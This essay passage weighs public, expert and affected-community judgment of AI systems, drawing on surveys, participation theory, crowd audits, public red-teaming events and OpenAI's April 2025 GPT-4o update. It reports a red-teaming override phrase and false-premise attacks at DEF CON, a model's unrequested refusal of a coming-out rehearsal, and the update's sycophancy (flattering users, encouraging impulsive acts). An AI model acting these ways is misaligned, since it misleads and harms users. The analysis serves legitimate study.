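| AI will have a positive impact on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% | McClain and colleagues |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% | McClain and colleagues |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% | McClain and colleagues |
| AI will be good for medical care | 84% | 44% | Stanford HAI |
| AI will be good for the economy | 69% | 21% | Stanford HAI |
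| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% | Stanford HAI |

Experts and the public differ by 39 points in their views of AI's overall impact, so the experts' view is a poor guide to public opinion. The public has not warmed to AI since that gap was measured. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, while 9% were more excited than concerned.

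On regulation, however, similar shares of experts and the public want more control and regulation of AI, according to the Benton Institute's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Pew study. Experts can evidently be optimistic about AI and still want it regulated more, so an expert board would not necessarily be softer on companies than the public would like.

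The gap is wider still between an AI company's staff and the public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with American adults. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. Yet the two groups largely agreed about what AI can already do. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment in general.

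The comparison has some limitations. Sacher and colleagues surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel and 1,334 employees in an internal poll covering every department, so many of the "insiders" may not be technical experts. Depending on the question, 12% to 21% of the public answered "don't know", and the percentages exclude them. Employees didn't have that option but could skip questions. When a polling firm repeated the survey with the public in September, the 39% had risen to 44%.

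Even so, the disagreement seems to be mainly about how fast AI will improve, which is a factual question. People who use the newest models every day may well have better evidence, and if they are right, much of the public is basing its advice on an underestimate of that speed. But they may also overrate the technology because they build it and earn their living from it. Either way, they have no special authority over how much unemployment a country should accept in return for faster medical research. Researchers outside the companies may also depend on industry for grants or computing power, and companies can influence who sits on an expert group.

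### Mixed boards, published reasons and declared interests

Defenders of expert review reply that good design can deal with much of this. A board can draw on professions other than AI research. Britain's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986, for instance, required the committee that advised on animal experiments to include at least one lawyer alongside its scientific members. Mixing professions makes members' errors less correlated, since a nurse or a benefits adviser is likely to be wrong about different things from a machine-learning researcher.

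If members publish their reasons, outsiders can examine the argument rather than trust the members' character. If the argument is too technical, they can ask a rival expert to examine it. Declaring interests is less effective. An employee whose income depends on a product still has that incentive after she discloses it, but readers can discount her opinion and a chair can keep her out of the vote. Excluding everyone with a connection to industry would avoid these conflicts, but it would also exclude many of the people who understand the newest systems.

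Public comment on drafts fits this model well because a board that looks for arguments does not need to count letters. If 5,000 people send the same text, the board has one argument to answer, and a single letter from a dialysis patient may contain another. That offers some protection against vocal minorities. The board might quietly skip objections it finds inconvenient, but requiring it to reply in writing to each distinct objection would make that harder.

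None of these measures satisfies the demand for an equal share of power. Having an elected government appoint the board, with the power to overrule it, would partly meet that demand, but having a company appoint its own board would not, however good the members are. In Anthropic's survey, 71% of Americans said they wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI.

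## The case for giving most weight to the people affected

Most members of a general crowd or an expert board will never suffer from the mistakes of the AI system they are judging, so some critics think neither group is the right judge. AI systems rarely harm everyone equally, and these critics argue that the people who bear most of the harm should have most of the say.

Suppose a city of a million adults replaces the staff on its telephone helpline with a voice system, and every adult calls once a year. The system mishandles 30% of calls from the 10,000 residents with a speech impairment, or 3,000 calls. It mishandles one in 5,000 calls from the other 990,000, or 198 calls. Overall, the system handles 99.7% of calls correctly, but the 1% of residents with a speech impairment experience 94% of its errors.

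When the city asks for comments, 500 people write in, and 450 of them (90%) have a speech impairment. People with speech impairments make up 1% of all citizens, so their weight ratio against the whole population is 90 ÷ 1 = 90. They make up 94% of the people the system failed, so their ratio against that group is 90 ÷ 94, or about 0.96. An official who dismissed the 450 as a vocal minority would discard nearly all the evidence of the fault.

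Experts could miss the problem too. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that a test's high average score across people and contexts can hide harm to a minority. A statistician could find the pattern in the helpline's records only if the city had noted which callers had a speech impairment.

### The intensity problem

Suppose that each successful call also saves five minutes of waiting, or about 83,000 hours a year in total. The system would probably win a referendum easily, because almost everyone outside the small group gains from it. It would probably win even if each failed call lost the caller more than about 26 hours through letters, office visits and delayed payments, in which case the system would waste more time than it saves.

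In political theory, the intensity problem is whether a majority that slightly prefers one option should defeat a minority that very strongly prefers another. The political scientist Robert Dahl posed it in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory* (Kendall and Carey, 1968) illustrates it with two couples deciding how to spend an evening. Three of the four people don't much care, but Mr Smith is exhausted and cares enormously about staying in to chat. Many people would say that he should have his way.

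Dahl thought that probably nobody would defend majority rule in every such case. Another theorist, Henry Mayo, granted that letting a lukewarm majority of 50% plus one overrule passionate dissenters would offend common sense and fair play. But he considered the example artificial and doubted that such a conflict would arise, except possibly with "alienated or permanent" minorities. People with speech impairments are a permanent minority on any question about voice systems, so Mayo's exception covers them.

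Kendall and Carey complain that Dahl gave no ethical reason for departing from majority rule and appealed to stability instead. That appeal does little for weak groups, because 10,000 people who struggle to use a helpline can't make a country hard to govern the way a large, angry minority can. According to *dahl preface to democratic theory*, a set of reading notes on adambrown.info, Dahl concluded that no constitutional or procedural rule could solve the problem, and that neither judicial review nor equal representation of the states in the US Senate had done so.

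Advocates for affected people offer a partial answer by looking at what people stand to lose instead of how strongly they feel. Someone who has never used the helpline may hate it on principle, while a caller who has lost a month's benefits may be too tired to complain. Counting failed calls would still show which of them the system had harmed.

### Arnstein's ladder of participation

Sherry Arnstein's *Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) sorted what officials called "participation" into eight rungs, by how much power citizens had over the result. Arnstein had advised the US government on citizen participation in Model Cities, a federal programme for rebuilding poor neighbourhoods.

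| Rung | What happens | Arnstein's category |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Residents govern the programme and manage it | Citizen power |
| 7. Delegated power | Residents hold most of the votes, or a veto | Citizen power |
| 6. Partnership | Residents and officials negotiate and share decisions | Citizen power |
| 5. Placation | A few residents advise, and officials decide | Tokenism |
| 4. Consultation | Officials ask for opinions in surveys and hearings | Tokenism |
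| 3. Informing | Officials tell residents about their plans | Tokenism |
| 2. Therapy | Officials treat residents' problems as personal failings to cure | Nonparticipation |
| 1. Manipulation | Residents sit on committees that exist to win their support | Nonparticipation |

Ovadya and colleagues' levels also rank processes by how much power an authority gives up, but Arnstein cared about who receives it. She defined participation as redistributing power to the "have-nots", the poor and mostly non-white residents excluded from politics. A citizens' panel representative of a whole city could have binding powers and still outvote the tenants of a block the city planned to demolish.

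Arnstein complained that people answer surveys without knowing their options. Survey after survey found that poor mothers wanted small playgrounds most. Most assumed they might get something if they asked for little. Arnstein suggests that playgrounds would have ranked lower if the mothers had known that free health insurance was possible.

Consultation sometimes changed decisions. In Denver, planners assumed that residents who paid high prices in local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the programme agreed to set up credit institutions instead. This depended on officials being willing to listen, because residents could not have forced them to. Only about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities shared significant power with residents, and all but one of those did so after residents made angry demands.

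### Token participation in AI

Critics have made similar complaints about participation in AI. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label images or solve picture puzzles on login pages do work that improves a product, often without pay or without knowing it. Consultation is a short project in which designers ask for people's views and then leave. Participation as justice requires a long partnership that benefits both sides, and Sloane and colleagues doubt that a company selling machine-learning products can manage it.

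A software company makes money by selling one product in many places at little extra cost, but the lessons of a consultation are specific to the place where it was held. If deaf patients at one hospital help design a chatbot, for example, their advice may not suit a hospital in another country with a different sign language. A company that takes participation seriously therefore has to pay for it again in each new setting, which reduces the advantage of selling the same product everywhere.

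*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) examines who ends up with the benefits by comparing two projects on neglected languages. In one, a volunteer community of over 400 people built tests for machine translation from English into 39 African languages. Because the volunteers share their work, a company with more data and computing power could profit from it and give nothing back. In the other, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days in 2018. They refused to give the recordings to companies and insisted that any technology built on them directly benefit Māori people.

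The Māori speakers could refuse because they held something that developers wanted. People whom a system merely scores seldom have that advantage.

### The families in Allegheny County

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using a tool that scores a family's risk of child maltreatment whenever someone reports the family to the county's hotline. The county presented the four-year project as a model of responsible AI governance. It had commissioned an ethical review and outside evaluations, and a public FAQ described community engagement as a priority and reported six meetings about the project.

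In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) examined who took part. The county's process evaluation lists agency staff, caseworkers and their supervisors, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. The families the tool screens do not appear as participants in any of the documents, so on this record their weight ratio is zero.

The record is incomplete, however. Only eight of the 22 documents that Pandey and Saxena studied concern Allegheny, and all eight are official or commissioned, so they may not mention everyone the county heard from. Some parents may have belonged to the advocacy groups. Affected families interviewed for a separate study in 2019 objected that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger to children. But Pandey and Saxena found no official document in which the county considered that objection, even to reject it. The ethical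 review focused on accuracy, and its authors found it hard to imagine an ethical argument against using the most accurate tool.

Pandey and Saxena cite a study which found that the tool alone would have produced a 20% disparity between the rates at which the county took up reports about Black and white children, and that caseworkers' judgment reduced this to 9%. Caseworkers evidently knew things that the score did not reflect, but they do not risk losing their own children when the score is wrong.

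Hearing from affected people may not be enough either. In Detroit, opponents of police facial recognition testified at the city council for months. The organiser Tawana Petty told councillors in 2020 that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents, and the council extended the contract anyway. Oakland, California, gives objectors more leverage. Its council may approve surveillance equipment only after considering the recommendation of a Privacy Advisory Commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena attribute Oakland's better record to four features: limits written into law in advance, a reviewing body independent of the police, a burden of proof that falls on the city, and yearly reports. Even there, the commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding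 documents the commission had requested.

### What surveys and averages lose

A county could try to reach families by survey instead, but surveys can misrepresent marginalised groups even when they describe the majority well. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from British health research. One survey presented as nationally representative put the smoking rate among Bangladeshi women at 1% and another put it at 6%, while the results for the white European majority showed no such discrepancy.

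Tahaei and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet examined whether AI surveys misrepresent marginalised people in this way, but their review of 44 papers gives some reason to worry. Fourteen papers claimed a representative sample, and 38 reported no testing of their materials before the survey began. The median quantitative study had 607 participants, so a group making up 1% of the population would contribute about six people. A larger sample would include more of them, but it would not fix a badly translated question or an online form that some people cannot use.

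Averages can also hide disagreement among the people a survey reaches. For the PRISM dataset, 1,500 people in 75 countries described in their own words how an AI model should behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) sorted the answers by the values they expressed. Truthfulness was the most popular, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But people meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted claims with sources or the consensus of experts, while others wanted unpopular views that they believed political correctness was hiding. A model that satisfied one of these groups might well seem untruthful to another.

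On other questions, people disagreed. About 15% of respondents mentioned whether a model should seem human. Of these, 57% wanted it to, 33% did not and 10% had mixed feelings. About 11% mentioned guardrails, the limits on what a model will discuss or do, of whom 65% were in favour and 23% against. One respondent described a model's refusal to help rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. A developer who combines such preferences into a single reward score will tend to follow the larger side and also lose conditions such as "unless the user asks for it".

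These findings support giving extra weight to affected people, but less directly than they might seem to. They show that users differ, and a developer could often respond by letting each user choose, so that no one is outvoted. Letting users choose works for a chatbot's tone but not for a guardrail that protects someone other than the user.

The answers are also limited as evidence. They averaged 40 words, came from English-speaking crowdworkers, and probably record whatever came to mind first. Two people who coded a sample agreed only moderately (a score of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked 50 of the participants' conversations with AI models. Twelve responses contained factual claims, nine of the twelve contained errors, and in two cases the user preferred the response with the most mistakes. People do not always notice when a system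 is failing them, which is a reason to keep experts involved.

### Exaggeration, spokespeople and the meaning of "affected"

If a city weights votes by how strongly people say they feel, everyone has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose 60 people favour a rule with a strength of 3 out of 10, and 40 oppose it with a strength of 4. The rule wins by 180 to 160. If the 40 all claim a strength of 10, it loses by 400 to 180. If the 60 then do the same, it wins by 600 to 400, and the weighting no longer affects the result. Kendall and Carey doubted that asking people in polls how strongly they agree measures intensity in any politically useful way. Quadratic voting is one attempt to discourage exaggeration, by charging voters more for each extra vote on the same question.

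Spokespeople may not represent their group. Arnstein cites a 1968 government study that found most Model Cities agencies were not working with groups that truly represented their neighbourhoods. The residents who took part tended to be upwardly mobile, and their consent was weak evidence of the views of the unemployed, the young or the very poor. Birhane and colleagues add that the people organisers fail to reach are typically the worst-off, who may read poorly, lack time or know nobody with connections. They also note that British colonial officials in Africa ruled through local chiefs and presented this as participation.

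A vocal minority can therefore form inside a minority group. The 450 people who commented on the helpline are 4.5% of the residents with speech impairments, and they may have more severe impairments or more free time than the rest. Group-aware consensus, a score that is high only when every cluster of like-minded voters tends to agree, cannot correct for this because it leaves out people who never vote.

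The word "affected" can also cover many groups. Bao and colleagues count any group as a legitimate stakeholder if a decision materially affects its "welfare, rights, institutional role, domain authority, or accountability obligations." In their example of a possible data leak at a hospital, the stakeholders include the patients, the compliance officers, the board and the contractor. By this definition, a system's developer is usually a stakeholder too.

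Even a narrow definition of the people affected can include people with opposing interests. In Detroit, councillor James Tate defended facial recognition on behalf of crime victims, who he said wanted every available tool. Some of those victims presumably live under the same cameras as the technology's opponents. In Allegheny County, a wrong child-welfare screening score can put an innocent family through an investigation or leave a child in danger, and the child cannot come to a meeting. Giving screened parents a veto might protect them but harm some of their children.

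Powerful groups can also use this argument. According to Democracy Paradox's *Robert A. Dahl* (2019), Dahl held that the minorities political systems protect are too often the rich and powerful. A company whose main product a regulator plans to ban has a great deal to lose, knows more about the product than anyone else and has full authority to speak for its owners. To exclude such a company, advocates must count only harm caused by the system, not losses caused by regulating it.

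### Signs of a claim to extra weight

Exposure to harm is the easiest sign to check. An organiser can look at error records, ask how serious and reversible the errors are, and find out whether people can avoid the system. Doing this before the consultation opens makes it harder to redefine the affected group afterwards to suit whoever took part. Exposure also varies in degree, so a resident whose benefits stop has a stronger claim than one who waits an extra minute.

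Another sign is knowledge that others lack, such as what the Denver residents knew about what their shopkeepers did for them. Its value does not depend on how many people have it, because one person can supply it and others can often verify it. People who are not exposed may have it too, as Allegheny's caseworkers did. People with such knowledge deserve a hearing and a reasoned reply, but the knowledge alone does not entitle them to extra votes.

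Someone who claims to speak for a group needs a mandate from it. Organisers can ask whether the group's members chose the spokesperson and can remove that person. Arnstein thought partnerships worked best when leaders answered to an organised community that could pay them and hire its own technical advisers. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* proposes a public record of how participants were recruited and which ones were intermediaries, so that nobody mistakes a service provider for the people it serves.

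By these tests, the family court judge in Allegheny had relevant knowledge but no exposure. A screened parent would have both, but no mandate to speak for other parents. An association elected by screened families could have all three, which would give it a strong claim to reserved seats or to a written answer to its objections, but not to decide alone. Birhane and colleagues argue that participation cannot replace democratic institutions, especially where the state uses force, and removing a child from a family is a clear use of force. Elected officials would still have to weigh the harm to wrongly investigated families against the danger to children whom nobody checks on.

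## How crowds compare with experts at judging AI systems

Supporters of public review and supporters of expert review disagree partly about the facts of who notices more problems and whose judgments are more accurate. A fair test would give a crowd and a panel of experts the same AI systems, questions and time, then compare their answers with an independent record of the harm each system did. Nobody seems to have run that test. Most studies look at a crowd alone or use the researchers' own opinions as the expert benchmark. The evidence is still useful, but it differs by task, because people who are good at thinking of possible harms may be poor at judging how serious they are.

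### Anticipating harm

*Crowdsourcing Impacts* (Barnett and Diakopoulos, 2022) examined whether ordinary people can foresee the effects of algorithms that American governments use. The data came from a service that helps journalists find newsworthy algorithms. For each algorithm, five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, read a short description, rated whether the algorithm could harm society and explained their rating. Barnett and Diakopoulos discarded explanations that gave no real reason, which left 2,560 covering 745 algorithms. They used software and their own reading to sort these into 21 topics, such as privacy, bias and financial costs.

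On average, one reviewer raised three topics per algorithm, two raised five between them, and five raised 8.7. The last figure somewhat overstates what the crowd found, because a little over two of the 8.7 topics were general verdicts such as "positive" or "neutral". But some of the additional topics were substantial, as with an algorithm that selected factories for inspection. Its designers were presumably thinking about risk and public safety. Some reviewers pointed out that if it led to unnecessary closures, workers could lose their jobs and health insurance, and their mental health might suffer.

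Barnett and Diakopoulos compared the workers' answers with a published list of six ethical concerns about algorithms and found only three of the six, all about poor evidence or unfair results. The workers did not clearly raise the other three: that nobody can tell how an algorithm reached its result, that it may gradually change how society works, and that nobody can be held responsible for its mistakes. This may be partly because they saw only a brief description and were not asked about responsibility. No experts did the same task, so experts might have missed some of these concerns too.

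The workers wrote their answers between 2019 and January 2022, before ChatGPT existed. If five workers did the task today, several might ask the same chatbot, and having five answers instead of one would then help much less.

*Beyond Bias Detection* (Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a comparison with experts. The researchers recruited 110 people online as "community auditors", each of whom assessed up to three of 13 government systems, such as one that allocates public housing and one that detects immigration fraud. To prepare, the auditors watched a short video about AI bias, had to answer two questions about it correctly, and read a sample audit by a fictional social worker.

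The auditors rated how risky a mistake by each system would be, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Immigration fraud detection averaged 4.33, while a system for optimising renewable energy averaged 3.20. The researchers had separately scored how severe the harm from each system could be on a five-point scale. The auditors' ratings tended to rise with those scores, but by only 0.14 points per step, or a little over half a point from the bottom of the scale to the top. The auditors therefore showed a weak tendency to agree with the experts, but these experts were the researchers who designed the study, and they may or may not have been right about the harm.

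About 37% of the variation in ratings came from some auditors being consistently stricter than others. A system rated by three strict auditors would look more dangerous than if three lenient ones had rated it, so a city that wants usable risk ratings needs many auditors for each system.

Jackson and colleagues also asked auditors which groups each system might harm, and compared the answers with the researchers' own list. In 81.5% of cases an auditor named at least one group on the list, but the average auditor named only about half of the listed groups. When race or ethnicity was on the list, auditors named it at least 86% of the time. They named gender 50% of the time, age 43% and parental status 29%.

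These omissions show why crowds can be better at listing harms than at voting on them. Suppose each auditor has a 29% chance of mentioning parents, independently of the others. With five auditors, the chance that at least one mentions them is 1 − 0.71⁵, or about 82%. Parents will therefore probably be on the list if the city collects every group that anyone mentions, but probably not if it keeps only the groups that a majority mentions.

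Auditors did not always want developers to prioritise the groups they had identified as at risk. Veterans and parents featured more among the groups auditors thought a system might harm than among those they wanted developers to focus on, while the reverse was true for poorer people. Jackson and colleagues see a gap between recognising bias and acting on it. The evidence for this is thin, because the differences were small and the question about priorities asked for the most important group, which forced auditors to leave some out.

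Another result gives more reason for caution. Ninety per cent of participants agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being, yet 49.5% agreed that algorithms should pursue only their main goals and leave those needs aside, so at least 39% agreed with both. Jackson and colleagues plausibly suggest that people may not have known what "main goals" meant. Even so, a council that had asked only the second question would have formed a very different idea of public values.

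### Finding faults

In public red-teaming, organisers invite people with no special training to provoke a system into bad outputs. *Reality Check* (2025) presents this as a complement to expert testing because the public may use a system in ways that experts would not consider, especially in other languages and cultures. Professionals do not always have a clear idea of what to look for. According to *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming inside organisations, red-teamers work with differing definitions of harm and too little guidance or research on users.

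The first large public red-teaming event took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, an annual hacking conference in the United States. Leading AI companies provided their models, according to *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, which Mislove (2023) wrote for the White House. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tested eight language models. Not all of them were hackers, since the organisers flew in 220 students from 18 states, according to *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*. Participants held 17,469 conversations with the models and submitted 2,702 attempts for judging.

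ITPro Today reported that the judges accepted 76% of these attempts for faulty mathematics, 61% for false claims about geography and 45% for false claims about the law. They accepted a much smaller share of attempts to get a model to excuse human rights violations (20%) or to say that one group of people was worth less than another (24%). These percentages cover only the attempts that people chose to submit, so they do not show how often the models failed in ordinary use, and the models are now obsolete.

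Telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, then a well-known trick, failed in all 580 attempts. Asking a question that contained a false assumption worked much better. When one participant asked how Qatar being the biggest iron producer affected the world economy, the model described Qatar's large reserves of high-quality ore, although Qatar is not a significant producer. A user could easily make this kind of mistake without meaning to test the model. The organisers' summary, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), warns that innocent users may steer a model towards the answer they want to hear.

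This suggests that ordinary users are well placed to find some faults, but not that they find faults experts miss, because no professional team tested the same models under the same conditions. The organisers had also chosen the 21 topics in advance, so the crowd could find new examples within those topics but had little reason to look for other kinds of harm.

The organisers of the 2024 event at DEF CON asked for better evidence. According to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024), participants tested a single model and looked for behaviour that significantly violated its published documentation. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, they had to show that their input was statistically likely to produce a bad output. The 495 participants produced 200 reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 in prizes, according to *To Err is AI* (2024). That is 0.4 reports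 per person, compared with 1.2 submissions per person the year before. Prizes averaged $37 per report. This figure excludes the work of the judges, who assessed every report by hand through the weekend.

The closest thing to a side-by-side trial took place in Asia later that year, when Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) tested how readily four language models produced cultural stereotypes in everyday use. It first brought 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies to Singapore. In December, another 308 people took part online over 12 days. Participants flagged responses they considered biased, and trained annotators decided whether to accept each one.

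IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) gives the results for both groups:

| Group | Responses flagged | Flags accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted flags per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 specialists, in person | 2,209 | 1,335 | 60.4% | 25 |
| 308 participants, online | 3,104 | 1,887 | 60.8% | 6 |

Flags from the specialists and the online participants were about equally likely to be accepted. The specialists produced four times as many accepted flags per person, but they worked in scheduled sessions, whereas the online participants could log in whenever they liked and may have spent only a few minutes on the task. The groups also came from slightly different sets of countries. An acceptance rate measures only whether people were right about what they flagged, not which biases each group missed.

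The specialists had also helped to decide what everyone should look for. In workshops before the event, Indian participants proposed testing for caste bias, and Vietnamese participants pointed out that prejudice in Vietnam is often against the young. Most of these specialists knew little about AI. They knew a language and a culture, which an engineer in California would lack but many ordinary residents of Hanoi or Chennai would share. This knowledge also helped in the testing, where 69% of the specialists' accepted flags came from conversations in regional languages. IMDA takes this as a sign that the models' safeguards are weaker outside English, though it adds that the testers' fluency had some influence.

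A public event can also identify skilled testers who have no formal credentials. In autumn 2024, 457 people enrolled in an online exercise open to any adult living in the United States. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser make factual errors and a film guide reveal spoilers. The organisers then chose testers from the 30 highest scorers for a second exercise, held alongside a security conference. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) say in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that this produced a team with varied backgrounds. Several of them work for the nonprofit that ran the exercises, and they do not report how many faults either group found. Still, the method is appealing because it lets anyone try and selects experts by what they can do.

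Finding a bad output is different from judging how dangerous it is. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that people gave very different harm ratings, sometimes 100 points apart, to prompts that said the same thing in different words. They seem to have reacted more to the wording than to the danger. Wording also swayed professional philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments, so lay and expert panels both need to be tested by showing reviewers the same content in different words and seeing whether their ratings change. Lay raters may also lack the knowledge to tell whether a passage about nuclear reactors would help anyone do harm, whereas a specialist can at least work out whether technical instructions would succeed.

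### Moral dilemmas and the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, a website where visitors chose whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, probably drew the largest crowd ever to judge an ethical question about AI. Each visitor saw 13 dilemmas in which the car's brakes could not prevent a death, and chose each time whether the car should swerve or continue. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

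*Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* lists, in order of strength, some preferences that appeared worldwide. The strongest was for sparing humans over animals, followed by sparing more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and people who obey the law over those who break it. Players also tended to spare people of high social status over those of low status, and people of a healthy weight over those who were overweight.

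The strength of these preferences varied between three clusters of countries: Western (North America, Europe and Commonwealth countries), Eastern (much of Asia) and Southern (Central and South America and territories once under French leadership). Players in the Western cluster were much more likely than others to strongly prefer saving the greater number. A single worldwide average would therefore describe some regions badly and be weighted towards the countries with the most players.

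The number of decisions makes the data look more representative of humanity than they are. Players chose to take part, and they needed internet access and some interest in an online game about car crashes. MIT News reports that the site collected at least 100 responses from each of 130 countries, which leaves 103 with fewer. Only 491,921 players gave details such as their age, income and politics, and among them the researchers found no marked differences in moral preferences by these traits. This suggests that a better balance of ages or incomes would not have changed the results much, but the finding doesn't cover people who would never visit such a site.

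Players also contributed unequally. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, a later study of the same project, reports 1.3 million respondents. If these respondents made the 39.61 million decisions, the average player made about 30, or more than two full rounds. The later study kept only people who had answered all 13 dilemmas and had not played again, which left 51,122, about 4% of all respondents.

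A bigger problem is that the results cannot show whether the crowd judged well, because there are no established correct answers to compare its preferences with. Experts have disagreed with the crowd, as when the German commission on automated driving rejected choosing victims by age, but this does not show who was mistaken. Here the crowd's judgment is best treated as information about what people will find objectionable. *How does the method change what we measure?* similarly argues that research on driving dilemmas in general can reveal where people's intuitions conflict with moral theories and regulations, but is not meant to prescribe how cars should behave.

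The Moral Machine also restricted what people could say by making them choose who would die. According to *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, participants in another survey preferred the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not this led to the best overall result. Moral Machine players could not choose a general rule like that. If they reluctantly spared the younger pedestrian when forced to choose, that does not show they want a car that estimates pedestrians' ages.

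Such crashes are also only a small part of what a regulator has to decide. A car may never face a clear choice between two groups of victims, but on every trip it has to choose how fast to pass a school and how much room to leave a cyclist. Those choices spread small risks among many people and involve trade-offs with journey times and costs that the Moral Machine did not mention. Someone could have firm views about the 13 dilemmas and no opinion on whether a car should slow from 30 to 25 miles per hour near parked vans, although the choice of speed probably affects more lives.

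### Checking facts

Factual claims provide a firmer standard for comparing crowds with experts. The closest controlled comparison is about news stories, not AI. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Jennifer Allen and colleagues took 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 Americans on Mechanical Turk rated the articles after seeing only the headline and opening sentence.

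The average rating from a small, politically balanced group of lay people agreed with the fact-checkers' average about as closely as the fact-checkers agreed with each other, even though the lay people did no research. This fits the reasoning behind the Condorcet jury theorem, since individual errors partly cancel out when people judge separately.

Professional fact-checkers often disagree with each other, so a crowd can match their level of agreement and still be wrong. The researchers also balanced the groups politically. A group of volunteers all from one side might do worse, particularly on stories about their own party.

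It is also uncertain how well the result would carry over to chatbots. False news stories often have sensational headlines that give readers a clue, but a chatbot can state true and false claims in the same calm tone. The answer about Qatar's iron ore would look fine to anyone who didn't already know it was wrong. In Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's small check of real conversations, users sometimes preferred the response with the most mistakes. A balanced crowd could reasonably do a first check of a model's claims about current events, but for the safe dose of a medicine, it would be quicker and safer to ask a pharmacist.

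### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users in a trial liked an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, but some of OpenAI's specialist testers felt that something was slightly wrong. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update in April 2025. Within days, the company had to withdraw it because the model had become sycophantic, meaning too flattering and agreeable.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model, besides flattering users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By then many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which made this behaviour more dangerous.

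Part of the cause was how OpenAI trained the model. In training, OpenAI scores responses with several reward signals, which measure things such as whether a response is correct, is safe, follows the Model Spec and is liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the new signal could do harm. Suppose a user describes a plan to quit a job and put all their savings into a friend's business. A candid response that points out the risks scores 8 on the existing signals and 5 on predicted thumbs-up ratings. A flattering response that calls the plan brave scores 6 and 9.

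| Weight on thumbs ratings | Candid response | Flattering response | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 6.0 | Candid |
| 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 | Candid |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 | Flattering |

The existing signals favour the candid response in every row, but the thumbs ratings outweigh them once they count for more than a third of the total. OpenAI has not published the weights it used. It believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks user feedback probably made the shift worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial separately, so the thumbs ratings were probably not the only cause.

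OpenAI then had several chances to notice the problem. Its automated tests mostly looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small share of users tried the new model while others kept the old one, and the results suggested that people liked the new one. Finally, staff who knew the Model Spec well tried the model. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style.

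OpenAI decided that the positive results outweighed these doubts and began the release on Thursday 24 April, a launch it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began fully restoring the earlier version on Monday.

The experts' warning was vague, so this case does not clearly show that the experts were right and the crowd was wrong. Testers may well have had similar feelings about earlier updates that turned out to be harmless, and OpenAI has not said how often that happened. Without that figure, nobody can tell how much a tester's unease should count. Users also helped reveal the problem, since their feedback was among the signals OpenAI watched over the weekend.

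This was mainly a failure of broad approval, and a vocal minority is not needed to explain it. People who click a thumbs button do choose themselves, and a few heavy users may have supplied many of the ratings. But the A/B test also drew on side-by-side comparisons and on how people used the model, and it pointed the same way. Giving every user exactly one vote would probably not have stopped the launch. (A small group of users later campaigned to keep GPT-4o, which raises a different problem.)

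The users were answering a narrower question than the one OpenAI needed to settle. People can tell whether a reply is pleasant to read, but it is much harder for them to judge whether months of such replies will make them more reckless or more isolated. A thumbs-up on a single answer contains almost no information about those long-term effects, and more ratings would only have measured the same preference more precisely.

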